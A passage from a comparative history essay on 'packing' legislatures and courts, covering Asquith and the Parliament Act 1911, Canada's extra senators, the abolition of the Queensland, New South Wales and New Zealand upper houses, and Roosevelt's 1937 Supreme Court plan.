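Asquith defended the threat mainly as a last resort after the voters had decided. Voters had considered the bill's principles in January 1910 and its details in December. No other government could survive, because the Commons would refuse it money, and he thought a third election in two years would give the same result. He quoted the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, who had written that the Lords must yield, or the Crown intervene, once it was clear that the Commons represented the nation's deliberate decision. Asquith asked his opponents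 what other constitutional way out there was if the Lords still refused.

Asquith also claimed to have behaved better than Grey. The Reform Bill had been through only one election, and Grey had demanded new peers while it was still in committee in the Lords. Asquith waited until the Lords had finished with his bill before he asked the King to act on the understanding.

By August the dispute was over whether Home Rule should go back to the voters, and Balfour had argued in opening the censure debate that no election had settled this. He accused Liberals of hardly mentioning Home Rule during the campaign. Asquith answered that Conservatives had mentioned it constantly, as a reason to vote against the Parliament Bill. Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister who had broken with his party, put Balfour's objection more sharply. He said the December election had either been a referendum on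 the Lords alone, and so gave no authority for Home Rule, or been an ordinary election about many things.

Rosebery's point is a strong objection to the claim that voters had approved Home Rule, but a much weaker one to the claim that they had approved the Parliament Bill, which had dominated the December campaign. If every general election involves too many issues to settle any one of them, an upper house can reject any bill and always demand another election. Rosebery himself thought that the Lords could not resist a measure backed by two elections.

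Balfour also objected more broadly that ministers should never be able to keep the same chamber and change its members until it agreed with them. If a country disliked the way its upper house worked, he said, it could reform the house by law. He recalled Lord Brougham, who had sat in Grey's cabinet, saying that the King had the power to create as many peers as he liked and the power to send a regiment of Guards to clear the House of Lords, but that doing one would be as unconstitutional as doing the other.

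This is a good argument for reform by statute. But the Lords could veto the statute, so in 1911 ministers could reform the chamber only on terms its majority accepted. Balfour had privately conceded months earlier that no other government was possible, and in the debate he offered no lawful way to overrule the peers.

The Conservatives had a stronger complaint about how Asquith obtained the promise. George V had been on the throne for six months when ministers asked him to commit himself before the Commons had passed the bill. Smith read out Asquith's statement from February 1910 that no constitutional statesman could ask for "a blank authority" over a measure that the Commons had never approved. Asquith said he stood by every word, because by November the Commons had passed three resolutions containing the bill's principles. That answer is weak, because the two Houses fought over the bill's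 details, which the resolutions did not contain.

The King also gave his answer without hearing from the opposition leaders. Morley thought it absurd to expect a prime minister to send the King to his opponents for advice. Rosebery agreed that ministers had no duty to do so, but thought the King could fairly have insisted on hearing from the opposition before granting so large a request.

Asquith kept the King's promise secret because making it public would have turned the December election into a contest about the King. A refusal would have done the same, since ministers would have resigned and explained why. This reasoning is persuasive for the weeks before the vote, and anyone who had read his April statement could guess roughly what he would ask for. It is weaker for the eight months afterwards, when the Lords amended the bill without knowing that the King had already committed himself.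 Balfour reportedly said later that he would have acted quite differently if he had known. Spender and Cyril Asquith, who defend the secrecy, concede that it may have been wiser to reveal the understanding soon after the election.

A secret threat to create peers is also less effective at making their creation unnecessary. If the diehards had known in January what they learned in the summer, they would have had less excuse for thinking the threat was a bluff.

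Some Conservatives talked of creating peers of their own in response. Lord Salisbury suggested that if the Liberals made 200 or 300 peers, the Conservatives could restore the balance when they returned to office. Midleton asked how the party could call the practice an outrage and then copy it within two or three years.

### Delay instead of a veto

The Parliament Act did not change the membership of the Lords, and the Conservatives kept their majority there. The Act removed the Lords' power to reject money bills and turned their veto on most other public bills into a power of delay, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*. The delay was at least two years from a bill's introduction, and a further Act in 1949 cut it to about one. The Lords kept a full veto over any bill to prolong the life of a Parliament beyond its legal limit, so a Commons majority could not postpone the next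 election on its own. The 1911 Act also reduced that limit from seven years to five.

The Act left a government with a firm majority in the Commons little reason to pack the Lords. Before 1911, a party that trailed by 400 votes in the Lords needed more than 400 new peers, or a credible threat to create them, but afterwards it needed none if it could wait. New peers could still save time, but a year or two is a weak reason to create enough of them to cause a constitutional crisis.

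Asquith still thought the delay a serious restraint, because a government with no clear mandate would hesitate to begin a drastic bill, and one late in its term might run out of time to force it through. His own government used the Act to pass Home Rule in 1914, after two years in which opposition in the north of Ireland grew into preparations for armed resistance. Spender and Asquith take this as a warning that prolonging a quarrel can lead to dangerous agitation outside Parliament. Packing would have settled the matter in the Lords sooner, but men ready to fight Home Rule probably would not have accepted it from a chamber full of new Liberals.

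The Act does not cover bills that begin in the Lords, or the regulations that ministers make under existing Acts. A government may also want more peers for ordinary reasons, such as having enough people to speak for it and sit on committees. So prime ministers kept appointing peers, and the Life Peerages Act of 1958 made this easier by allowing them to appoint people whose heirs would not inherit the seat.

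### Appointing peers in 2026

In 2026 the law still sets no limit on the number of new life peers or the size of the House. In 2017 a committee set up by the Lord Speaker, who presides over the chamber, proposed shrinking the House to 600 members, with one appointment for every two departures until it reached that size. Parliament never made the proposal law, so prime ministers could ignore it.

The main formal check is the House of Lords Appointments Commission, an independent body set up in 2000. It recommends some non-party members, and it examines party nominees and advises on whether anything in their conduct or finances makes them improper choices. It does not decide how many peers each party should have or whether a nominee's political views justify a seat. The prime minister can overrule it, as Boris Johnson did in 2020 when he went ahead with a peerage for Peter Cruddas, a businessman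 and Conservative donor.

A commission that checks nominees one at a time would therefore do little to stop 200 respectable people nominated at once, and Asquith's list might well have passed. By convention the monarch would then follow the prime minister's advice. But Edward VII would not create peers to overrule the Lords until after a second general election, and Asquith did not treat that as a breach of the King's duty. A modern monarch might try to impose the same condition on a prime minister who wanted hundreds of peers to win one vote, though this has not been tested since 1911.

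## Extra members in the upper chambers of Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Since 1867 Canada has had a written cap on how many members a government can add to its upper chamber, which Britain never adopted. Senators are appointed, and each part of the country has a fixed number of seats. Sections 26 to 28 of the Constitution Act 1867 let the Crown exceed that number by a few seats for a limited time. Queensland, New South Wales and New Zealand also had appointed upper chambers, but with no effective cap. Governments in all three added members who were expected to vote to abolish the chamber, and those in Queensland and New Zealand did so.

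### Canada's extra senators

John A. Macdonald, who became Canada's first prime minister, did not want the clause. He argued in 1865 that a fixed number of seats would stop ministers from "swamping" the upper house, and he did not expect a lasting deadlock between the two houses. The British government was less sure of this. At the London conference of 1866, the Canadian delegates rejected a deadlock clause three times. Each time the colonial secretary, Lord Carnarvon, told them he wanted one, and they finally agreed, according to a background paper for Canada's Parliament (Dunsmuir 1990).

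The delegates insisted that new senators come equally from the three divisions of the country, because Nova Scotia and New Brunswick feared that Ontario would use extra seats to outvote the smaller provinces. The Crown could add only three or six senators to a Senate of 72. Carnarvon told the House of Lords that he "could have wished that the margin had been broader".

The number of extra senators allowed rose as Canada expanded. The current text, in Department of Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*, allows four or eight, from four divisions: Ontario, Quebec, the Maritime provinces and the West. In 1990 the Senate normally had 104 seats, and section 28 set a maximum of 112. Eight new senators who reliably vote with the government can reverse a defeat by seven votes or fewer, but they are little help to a government that trails by twenty.

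Section 27 makes the additions temporary. Once a division exceeds its normal 24 senators, no one can join it until departures bring it back to 24. A prime minister who adds two senators for Ontario therefore gives up the next two ordinary appointments there. The rule can be awkward for a small province. If the two extra Maritime senators come from Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, a vacant seat in Prince Edward Island may have to stay empty.

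The clause was the kind of compromise Parliament could have made in 1719, but its final wording did not say when a government could use it. Under an earlier draft, a government could use it only after the Senate had rejected a money bill once, or any other bill three times, and only if two of the three divisions in the Commons supported the bill. The drafters dropped these conditions, probably because they expected the Crown to judge each case.

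The Crown did so in 1874. Alexander Mackenzie, a Liberal who had just taken over from Macdonald, had asked for six extra senators in December 1873. He had no quarrel with the Senate yet. His complaint was that 29 of the 31 senators appointed since 1867 were Conservatives, and he wanted a counterweight and more people to argue the government's case. (Conservatives later said that six or seven of those appointed had been Liberals.)

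Lord Kimberley, then colonial secretary, refused. He held that the Crown could add senators only if the two houses disagreed so seriously and permanently that the government could not carry on unless the Crown intervened. The government also had to show that the few senators the Crown could add would solve the problem. Mackenzie did not meet the first condition, and by his own figures six more Liberals would probably not have given him a majority.

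The refusal became public in 1876, after the governor general mentioned it on a visit to British Columbia. The Senate's Conservative majority then passed a resolution endorsing Kimberley's decision and calling any looser use of the clause an infringement of the chamber's independence. Those senators had an interest in the outcome, because Mackenzie's nominees would have diluted their votes. But Dunsmuir finds that most later commentators also thought the clause was meant for serious deadlocks. Eugene Forsey, who wrote the fullest study of the clause, allowed for at least one exception, a newly elected government with no senators.

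Kimberley could refuse because he did not answer to Mackenzie. By 1931 Canada was independent in law, and the Crown had to follow the advice of Canadian ministers. In practice, the power to add senators had passed to the prime minister, the person most likely to want the extra votes.

### The goods and services tax

In 1990 Brian Mulroney, the Progressive Conservative prime minister, became the first to use the clause. The Commons had passed his bill for a goods and services tax (GST), a 7% tax on most purchases, but the Liberals controlled the Senate. Their leader, Jean Chrétien, wanted "a quick vote to kill the GST", according to the CBC's *When Brian Mulroney upsized the Senate to pass the GST*.

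The Queen approved eight extra senators on 27 September, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Queen OKs Mulroney's Plan to Expand Canadian Senate* (1990). Liberal senators obstructed the bill for weeks, but it passed in December by a vote usually reported as 55 to 49. If all eight new senators voted for it, the bill would have failed 49 to 47 without them.

Ministers defended the appointments by arguing that the elected Commons must prevail over an appointed Senate. Harvie Andre, who managed the government's business in the Commons, complained that it was apparently no longer enough to win a majority and then introduce a programme. The principle is strong, but the government's claim to a mandate was weaker than Asquith's in 1911, because the 1988 election was mainly about free trade with the United States and Mulroney did not call another before he added senators.

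Mulroney met Kimberley's second condition, since eight senators were enough. It is doubtful that he met the first, because he had a majority in the Commons and the Senate could not remove him. The Senate had not yet taken its final vote on the tax when he asked for the new members. By contrast, Foucher (2021), in *Le onzième sénateur*, suggests a real threat to the government's survival, writing that the additions let it stay in power by narrowly escaping a vote of confidence.

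Opponents challenged the appointments in court, and in 1991 the appeal courts of British Columbia, Ontario and New Brunswick upheld them. The wording of section 26 does not require a deadlock, so Kimberley's test had depended on whether those advising the Crown were willing to apply it. The Act itself set the cap and the regional shares, and Mulroney kept to both.

The Progressive Conservatives won only two seats at the next election, in 1993. Voters had many other reasons to reject them, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the extra senators. The Liberals came to power and kept the tax.

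### Queensland, 1917 to 1922

Mulroney needed his new senators to pass a tax, but Labor in Queensland needed members who would vote to abolish their own seats. The governor appointed members of the state's upper house, the Legislative Council, for life on the advice of ministers, and no law limited their number.

Labor won office in 1915 under T. J. Ryan, and the Council soon began blocking its bills. In December the Council voted 26 to 3 against his first bill to abolish it, according to a Queensland Parliament history. Ryan would have needed 24 reliable new members to win that vote.

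He first put abolition to a referendum. On 5 May 1917, 179,105 people voted against it and 116,196 voted for it, so the Council survived with about 61% of the vote. Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of the Upper House* (2001) points out some problems with the poll: it took place on the same day as a federal election, and opponents of the Council had to vote "for" the bill that abolished it. The wording may have confused some voters, but confusion can't easily explain a majority of almost 63,000.

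The government then began appointing new members. Labor gained thirteen members by 1918 and three more in 1919, but the Council still voted down its own abolition. The governor, Sir Hamilton Goold-Adams, refused to appoint any more. He retired early in 1920, and on his recommendation William Lennon, the Labor Speaker of the lower house, became lieutenant-governor. On 19 February Lennon appointed fourteen more Labor members, which brought the total to thirty and gave the party its first majority in the Council.

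Edward Theodore, who had succeeded Ryan as premier, said publicly that he would not use the new majority to abolish the Council without "a definite mandate" from the people. Labor then narrowly won the 1920 election. In October 1921 Theodore introduced an abolition bill, which passed the lower house by 51 votes to 15 and its second reading in the Council by 28 to 10. Queensland Parliament's *Parliamentary Debates* (1921) records that the Council voted 27 to 9 the same night against an amendment that would have required another referendum.

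Both sides claimed to speak for the people. P. J. Leahy, an opponent of the bill, said that a general election could not cancel a referendum on the specific question, and that Labor had won in 1920 with about 20,000 fewer votes than its rivals. A. J. Jones, the minister in charge of the bill, replied that Labor had also won in 1918, by 48 seats to 24, after its opponents had made the Council an issue. Leahy had the stronger argument. Voters could easily have supported Labor for other reasons, and the government could simply have held another referendum to find out whether they had changed their minds about the Council.

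Theodore also argued more generally that a second chamber was an obstruction if it disagreed with the first, and said, "If it is an echo, it is no longer necessary." The Council was by then an echo because his party had put thirty members into it. His point about obstruction is stronger, since a chamber of life appointees had no obvious right to overrule an elected one. But that also supports having an elected upper house, which several of the bill's opponents said they would accept.

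Leahy said that the new members had entered the Council "pledged to abolish" it. He claimed that they would have saved it in a secret ballot, but no one could test that. His own side offered little resistance. Only 40 of the 56 members attended the start of the debate, and two of those left before the vote.

Some former members asked the King to refuse assent, complaining of a "specially created majority". Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, treated the question as a local matter and advised the King to assent. The Council ceased to exist on 23 March 1922, and Queensland has had a single chamber since.

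### Lang's twenty-five

New South Wales also had a Legislative Council of life members. In December 1925 the Labor premier, Jack Lang, had 25 new members appointed, the largest batch in the state's history. The governor objected to "flooding" the Council but agreed after consulting the Dominions Office in London, as the Manawatu Standard's *Upper House* (1926) reported.

The governor may not have known why Lang wanted the members. In a letter of 4 December, Lang said he had not told the governor whether the government intended to abolish the Council in that Parliament. He quoted the letter in April, in a press report headed *Council Abolition*, to show that he had not deceived anyone.

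Labor's councillors had signed a pledge to do their utmost "on all occasions" to carry out the party platform, including abolition of the council. *To Abolish Council* printed the pledge in full. Lang said that voters wanted to be rid of life members, some of whom were still making laws forty years after the governments that appointed them had gone. He also said he would not hold a referendum.

The government introduced its bill on 20 January 1926. In February the Council refused, by a majority of six, to put it back on the agenda. The Spectator (1926) commented that Lang had wrongly assumed his nominees would vote for "political suicide". He had threatened to take away their title of "Honourable" and their free travel on Sydney's trams if they resisted.

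Four of the 25 did not vote. Neither did another Labor member, whom an earlier government had appointed. A few of the absent members were ill or abroad, so not every absence was necessarily a broken promise. Lang would still have lost by two if all four new members had supported the bill, and by one if the other Labor member had too.

Lang also had little hold over the new members once they had taken their seats. Labor could expel a councillor from the party but could not take away a seat he held for life. Threatening him with the loss of his title and tram pass was a weak sanction, particularly as abolition would have taken away the seat he had just received. Members who pledge to pass a single tax or reform do not face this loss, because they keep their seats afterwards.

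Lang told reporters that the Council would go even if it took "a fight of twenty rounds", but he had not abolished it when he lost office in 1927. Two years later his opponents passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the Council or to repeal the requirement itself. Lang returned to power in 1930 and tried to repeal the law without a referendum, but the courts stopped him, and the Privy Council gave the final ruling in 1932.

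The two houses later began electing the Council's members, but Labor still wanted to abolish it. A bill to do so failed in 1946 on the casting vote of the Council's president, after the opposition brought a member from hospital to vote, according to *N.S.W. Vote to Abolish Legislative Council*. In a 1961 referendum, voters chose to keep the chamber.

### New Zealand's "suicide squad"

New Zealand removed the limit on the size of its Legislative Council in 1861. Thirty years later a Liberal government asked for extra members after the Council wrecked its bills. The governor refused, but the government appealed to London, which overruled him. Palmer (2017), a former prime minister, describes the dispute in *The Constitutional Significance of the Abolition of the Legislative Council in 1950*. Members appointed from 1891 served seven-year terms that governments could renew, and the Council gradually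 became a place to reward loyal supporters.

Parliament passed a law in 1914 to replace the Council with an elected chamber that no government could swamp with appointees. Ministers had to appoint extra members to get even this reform through the Council. The First World War then brought a coalition government, which the Liberals agreed to join only if the new system did not take effect, and it never did.

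Sidney Holland, the leader of the National Party, won the 1949 election after promising to abolish the Legislative Council. He announced 26 new members a few days before Parliament met in 1950, according to Te Ara's *Abolition of the Legislative Council* (2009). NZHistory gives a total of 29 for 1950, which brought the Council to 53, and reports that all of them had promised to support the abolition bill. The opposition called them the "suicide squad". Palmer suggests that Holland made the later appointments because some of the first group may have changed their minds.

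That gave him 29 new members against 24 old ones, so he could lose two to the other side and still win by one. On 15 August the Council approved the bill's second reading by 27 votes to 20. The newspaper report *Upper House* noted that two supporters and three likely opponents were absent. Every new member who voted was in favour, and the older members opposed the bill whatever their party. *Bill Is Now Law* reported that the bill passed its third reading three days later by 26 to 16, with the vote again split between new and old members.

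Holland argued in his defence that he had promised abolition before an election and won it. W. J. Polson, who led the Council for the government, added that the Council had lost so much power over the years that the public no longer thought of it as part of the legislature. Labour was poorly placed to object because it had often said it wanted to abolish the Council too, and had filled the chamber with its own supporters during fourteen years in power. It offered only token opposition in the lower house.

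Holland also promised to look for a replacement. Sir William Perry, a National supporter among the older members, proposed an amendment to keep the Council until June 1952 so that a committee could consider the alternatives first, but the Council rejected it by 28 votes to 18. The Council was abolished on 1 January 1951. In 1952 a committee proposed a 32-member senate with power to delay bills for two months, but the government did nothing about it. According to Palmer, the offer to consider a replacement had helped Holland keep the support of colleagues who believed in a second chamber. He had much less reason to create one after the Council was abolished.

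### Consent from members appointed to give it

A requirement that a chamber agree to its own abolition protects it only if its members might refuse. Holland had secured promises of support from enough people before the debate began. The 27 votes for the second reading therefore showed only the government's position, which his election pledge had already made clear, and not the Council's independent consent.

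The older members did not necessarily give a better answer. They were also government appointees, often chosen for party reasons, and they had seats to lose. New Zealand's older councillors put aside their party differences to vote against abolition. They may have done so on principle, but people defending their own seats would have voted the same way.

Lang's missing members plainly kept enough independence to disappoint him, but they do not prove that the others' promises were worthless as consent either. Their refusal is also hard to read as a judgement on the Council, because they had just received comfortable seats for life, and members of an appointed chamber are poor judges of whether it should exist, whoever appointed them.

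The better test is whether anyone outside the chamber had agreed to abolition. In New Zealand, Holland had included the question of abolition in his election programme, and the main opposition party had no strong objection. In Queensland, voters had rejected abolition in a referendum under Ryan, and Theodore's government turned down a proposal to hold another. The case for New Zealand's abolition is therefore stronger, although only new members voted for it on the third reading in the Council.

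Berriedale Keith, a constitutional scholar who argued with Theodore in the London *Times*, thought that Labor had ended the Queensland Council's independence when it swamped the Council with new members, before the vote to abolish it. He doubted that Theodore would bother to remove "a subservient tool". He was wrong about Theodore's intentions, but probably right that the Council was no longer independent. After February 1920 the government could pass almost anything through it, so there was little check left for abolition to remove.

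Packing also turned some of the Council's natural defenders against it. Leahy explained that opposition members in the lower house voted for the bill because they disliked the Council's Labor majority and hoped to create a better chamber when they returned to power. They won power in 1929, but the Depression soon took priority over restoring the Council.

Abolishing a chamber was harder to reverse than an ordinary decision made by a packed chamber. A later majority can repeal a tax, and Canada's extra seats disappear as senators leave. A chamber that has voted to abolish itself cannot reconsider, and restoring it requires the lower house to agree to share its power again. A new member's promise to vote a certain way is therefore a weak basis for a permanent decision, and the same would be true if someone created digital minds to vote for succession.

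In 1934 Queensland's Labor government gave its voters the protection it had denied them in 1921, passing a law that barred anyone from bringing back an upper house without a referendum. According to Founding Docs, an Australian collection of constitutional documents, the same law stopped any Parliament from lasting more than three years. Leahy had warned that a single chamber might extend its own life indefinitely.

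## Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court

Like Asquith, President Franklin Roosevelt had a majority in the elected legislature and faced a body whose members voters could not remove. Congress passed most of his New Deal, a programme of economic recovery and reform during the Depression, with little dissent. But the nine Supreme Court justices, who served for life, could strike those laws down. None of them died or retired in his first term, so he had no seats to fill.

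The Court struck down much of the programme in 1935 and 1936, as Cushman recounts in *The Court-Packing Plan as Symptom, Casualty, and Cause of Gridlock* (2013). In May 1935 it rejected pensions for railway workers by 5 votes to 4. Three weeks later all nine justices voted against the National Industrial Recovery Act, the centre of Roosevelt's industrial policy. A 6 to 3 majority ended his main farm programme in January 1936, and in June the Court held that New York could not set a minimum wage for women.

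Four new justices could have turned the farm ruling into a 7 to 6 win for the government. But even with six, the government would have lost the industrial act case 9 to 6. After the ruling on that act, a columnist wrote that packing the Court had become "ridiculous to think of now".

### Why Roosevelt chose packing

The idea of a fifteen-member Court was circulating among Roosevelt's associates by January 1934, a year before the Court first ruled on a New Deal law. *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan* (Leuchtenburg, 1966) quotes a magazine report about it. In late 1935 Roosevelt twice reminded colleagues of the British threat to create hundreds of peers, though he mistakenly named Lloyd George instead of Asquith and connected the threat with Irish self-government. Harold Ickes, his interior secretary, recorded packing the Court as one of the options Roosevelt listed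 that December, and called it "a distasteful idea".

At that stage Roosevelt preferred something much closer to the Parliament Act. He described to the cabinet a constitutional amendment under which a law the Court had struck down would become valid if Congress passed it again after an intervening congressional election. The Court could have delayed a law but not vetoed it, and voters would have had a chance to intervene.

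Roosevelt gave up on a constitutional amendment mainly because it would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. He complained that thirteen states with 5% of the voters could block it. Some of his advisers also thought the justices, not the Constitution, were at fault. Congress could change the number of justices by an ordinary law.

In November 1936 Roosevelt won every state but two, but Cushman notes that Roosevelt had carefully avoided making the Court an issue in the campaign. Unlike Asquith, who could say that voters had known about his plans for the Lords, Roosevelt could claim only that voters supported the New Deal.

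### The bill of 5 February 1937

Roosevelt announced his bill on 5 February 1937 without first consulting the Democratic leaders in Congress. It would have let him appoint one new judge for each federal judge who had reached 70, had served for at least ten years and did not retire. He could have added up to fifty judges across all the federal courts, including up to six on the Supreme Court, for a total of fifteen justices. Six justices were over 70. The average age on the Court was 71, the highest in its history to that point, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society.

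Roosevelt presented the bill as a way to speed up the courts and bring in "new blood", but its details did not fit that purpose well. The number of new judges depended on the ages of the sitting judges, not on the number of waiting cases. A president could appoint a man one month short of 70 who had never been a judge, and the bill would not have added another judge alongside him for ten years. It would also have added no more justices once the Court had fifteen members. The oldest justice, Louis Brandeis, was 80 and had voted to uphold several of the laws his colleagues struck down.

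The number of votes Roosevelt needed on the Court explains the figure of six better. *Court-Packing* (Braver, 2020) argues that moderate southern Democrats in the Senate would have accepted two extra justices. But Roosevelt had promised the next seat to one of those moderates, Senate majority leader Joseph Robinson, and wanted a New Deal majority that did not depend on him. If the Court split as it had over the farm programme, the government would win 9 to 6 with six new justices, and would still win 8 to 7 if Robinson joined the other side. With only two new justices, it would lose 6 to 5 even if both voted its way.

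In a radio address on 9 March, Roosevelt said the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". In a passage reprinted by Teaching American History, the Senate Judiciary Committee later quoted the speech as an admission that he wanted different rulings.

On 22 March Burton Wheeler, the Montana Democrat who led the opposition in the Senate, read the committee a letter from Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Hughes wrote that the Court was up to date with its work. He argued that more justices would slow it down because there would be more people to consult and persuade. Brandeis and Willis Van Devanter, one of the most conservative justices, had approved the letter.

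In his letter, Hughes answered the argument about efficiency but did not show that the Court was right about the New Deal. Roosevelt had already begun to defend the bill by criticizing the Court's New Deal rulings, so the letter probably damaged his credibility more than his main argument. He could have called openly for different judges from the start, but he began with old age and crowded courts, which gave his opponents a claim they could easily disprove.

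### The bill in Congress

Democrats held 75 of the 96 Senate seats and a very large majority in the House. But the dispute did not simply follow party lines, as Balkinization's *some notes on court packing then and now* (2017) points out, and many of the leading opponents were Democrats. No Gallup or Roper poll taken during the fight found majority support for the plan.

Hatton Sumners, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, opposed the bill from the first day, and most of his committee soon joined him. He thought better pensions would persuade Van Devanter and another conservative, George Sutherland, to retire. He rushed a pension bill through the House, and it was in force as law by 1 March. Because his committee could delay the court-packing bill for months, Roosevelt had to start in the Senate, where members faced re-election less often and were harder to pressure.

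Henry Ashurst, who chaired the Senate committee, supported the bill in public but privately helped to delay it. The government stopped calling witnesses after two weeks. The bill's opponents then called seventy, and the hearings went on until 23 April. Delay helped the opponents because a filibuster was easiest late in the session, when senators wanted to leave Washington before the summer heat.

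On 18 May the committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill. Its report, published on 14 June and reprinted in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*, called the bill "a needless, futile, and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". Most of the argument was more careful. The committee was willing to assume that the Court had been wrong, and even that it had taken over decisions that belonged to Congress, but it objected that a later government could use the same method for opposite ends. Workers who wanted a Court that would uphold minimum wages might later face one enlarged to allow lower wages and longer hours.

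The report also suggested a better way to deal with elderly judges. Congress could propose an amendment setting fixed terms or a retirement age, which would bring in new judges under every president. This served the bill's stated purpose well, but it did less to answer Roosevelt's complaint that a few states could block an amendment while the Court went on striking down laws. The committee replied that the country should wait for justices to leave in the normal course of events, and that delay was "not a heavy price to pay". Delay may have caused serious hardship for people who needed a minimum wage or a pension during the Depression.

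Van Devanter announced his retirement on the day of the committee's vote. The Court had also begun to uphold important New Deal laws, so Roosevelt needed new justices less than he had in February.

In July Robinson introduced a milder version, which raised the age from 70 to 75 and let the president add no more than one justice a year. The annual limit would have slowed a change of majority but not prevented it, and opponents were no more willing to accept this version.

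More than forty senators were ready to speak against the substitute and had prepared 125 amendments to prolong the debate. Ending debate then required a two-thirds vote, and Robinson said he had only a narrow majority for the bill. On 13 July Sumners told the House that his committee would not release a court bill even if the Senate passed one. Robinson died the next day, and on 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. That ended the plan to add seats, though Congress passed minor changes to lower-court procedure that August.

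Historians disagree about how close Roosevelt came to enlarging the Court. Cushman cites several who believe the bill never had much chance, because Sumners could block it in the House and a minority could block it in the Senate. Keck (2020), in *The History and Legitimacy of Court Expansion*, thinks the plan would probably have passed if events had gone differently. In mid-February Roosevelt's treasury secretary put its chances in the Senate at no better than even. The final vote of 70 to 20 came after the hearings, the favourable rulings and the retirement, so it exaggerates how weak the plan was at the start.

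The committee system and the Senate's rules on debate did as much to stop the bill as any principle of judicial independence. A British prime minister with the monarch's agreement could create peers in days, but Roosevelt needed the consent of both chambers of Congress, and in practice of two-thirds of the Senate, which gave his opponents five months to organise. Many of the Democrats and Republicans who fought the bill together also resisted later New Deal measures, and Roosevelt found it much harder to pass reforms after 1937.

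### *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*

According to a popular account, Roosevelt's bill failed but frightened the Court into ruling as he wanted. The best-known evidence is *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, a case that Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid, brought under Washington state's minimum wage law. On 29 March 1937, seven weeks after Roosevelt announced his plan, the Court upheld the law by 5 to 4. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted against New York's minimum wage law the year before, was in the majority.

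But the bill cannot explain Roberts's vote in *Parrish*, because he had already cast it in private on 19 December 1936, almost seven weeks before the announcement. Justice Harlan Stone was ill that day and the others divided 4 to 4, so the Court waited for him to return. Stone, who reliably supported such laws, then cast the fifth vote. Roberts had also voted, before the November election, to hear the case.

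Historians still disagree about why Roberts voted as he did. In one account, which Braver associates with Cushman, Roberts followed legal reasoning that had been developing in earlier cases. Others think he was influenced by public anger over the New York decision, the size of Roosevelt's victory or the growing likelihood of some action against the Court. These explanations can overlap, since a judge may find an existing legal argument more persuasive when the alternative looks dangerous.

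Braver gives some of the credit to bills that would have limited the Court's powers without adding justices. Members of Congress introduced twelve between January and June 1935 and eight more in January 1937, too late to affect Roberts's vote in December 1936. The effect of the first twelve is hard to separate from fear of packing, because newspapers and politicians had been discussing a larger Court since 1934. Roberts could easily have known that packing was possible, even though he could not have known about the bill of February 1937.

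The dates do not show whether the plan influenced later cases. In April the Court upheld a law protecting trade unions, and in May it upheld Social Security, the new system of old-age and unemployment insurance. The justices voted on both after Roosevelt had announced his plan. Some historians doubt that it influenced the justices, who could see how much opposition it faced. This argument is stronger for May than for April, when the hearings were still going on. But Roberts had already changed his position on minimum wages before Roosevelt announced the plan, so he might have cast his later votes without the threat.

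Roosevelt got his majority soon afterwards through ordinary vacancies. Sutherland, the other justice whom Sumners had hoped a pension would persuade to leave, retired in January 1938. Stanley Reed replaced him, and Braver calculates that this gave the New Deal a reliable majority even without Roberts. By July 1941 Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices.

### Changes in the Court's size, 1789 to 1869

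Roosevelt's supporters pointed out that Congress had often changed the number of justices. The committee replied that almost every change since John Adams's presidency had served administrative purposes. The historical record gives some support to both arguments.

| Year | Number of seats | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 6 | Congress set up the Court |
| 1801 | 6 to 5, at the next vacancy | The outgoing Federalist Party wanted to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment |
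| 1802 | Back to 6 | Jefferson's party repealed the cut before any seat disappeared |
| 1807 | 6 to 7 | Kentucky, Tennessee and Ohio needed a justice |
| 1837 | 7 to 9 | Newer states needed justices, and Andrew Jackson's party wanted the appointments |
| 1863 | 9 to 10 | California and Oregon needed a justice, and Republicans wanted another pro-Union vote |
| 1866 | 10 to 7, as seats fell vacant | Republicans wanted to deny Andrew Johnson appointments |
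| 1869 | 7 to 9 | Republicans restored two seats after Ulysses Grant became president |

Supreme Court justices also travelled to hear cases in regional circuit courts, a practice called "circuit-riding", and from 1802 each circuit had its own justice. If Congress created a circuit for new states, it had to find another justice to serve there. Braver argues that this practice limited what parties could do, because they expected to add seats only when new states needed them.

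The expansion of 1807 fits his argument well. It passed the House by 82 to 7, and six of the seven votes against it came from Jefferson's party, which would gain the appointment. The motives in 1837 were more mixed. Jackson signed the law on his last full day in office and filled both seats with men he expected to agree with him. But in 1826, western members of his party had supported adding three justices even though their opponent, John Quincy Adams, would have chosen them. The rival Whigs won the presidency and Congress in 1840 but did not add seats in return. No new state had joined since 1837, so they could not cite the need for a new circuit as a reason.

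Abraham Lincoln had a stronger motive to pack the Court in 1863 than Roosevelt did in 1937. He was fighting a civil war, and many Republicans feared that justices sympathetic to the South would undermine him. One newspaper had called for four new seats, and a senator had proposed abolishing the Court and starting again. Congress instead placed six of the eight states that lacked a justice into existing circuits and added one seat for the other two. Lincoln appointed Stephen Field to it, a Democrat who supported the Union and later voted against important Republican laws.

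The changes of 1866 and 1869 are much harder to explain by the needs of the circuits. The 1866 cut left the circuits short of justices, and Congress made it during a bitter dispute with Johnson over how to rebuild the South after the war. Some historians think Congress wanted an odd number of members to avoid ties, but a speaker in the 1869 debate said that it had made the cut "with some reference to political considerations".

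The added seats soon affected a major case. The Court had ruled by 5 to 3 that the government could not make people accept paper money for debts they were already owed. One of the five then retired. Under the 1866 law, that would have left a Court of seven, with no vacancy and a 4 to 3 majority against paper money. Because Congress had raised the number to nine, Grant could appoint two justices, and in 1871 the Court reversed its ruling by 5 to 4. Historians dispute whether he chose them to get the ruling reversed, though Braver thinks it likely.

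Braver accepts this as the one successful case of packing, but thinks it reveals little about the risks today. Johnson had quarrelled with the Republicans without winning back the Democrats, so neither party felt it had lost a seat. Braver says this may explain why Democrats never retaliated, but the evidence is thin. Even if he is right, the episode was still a case of packing.

### When the convention began

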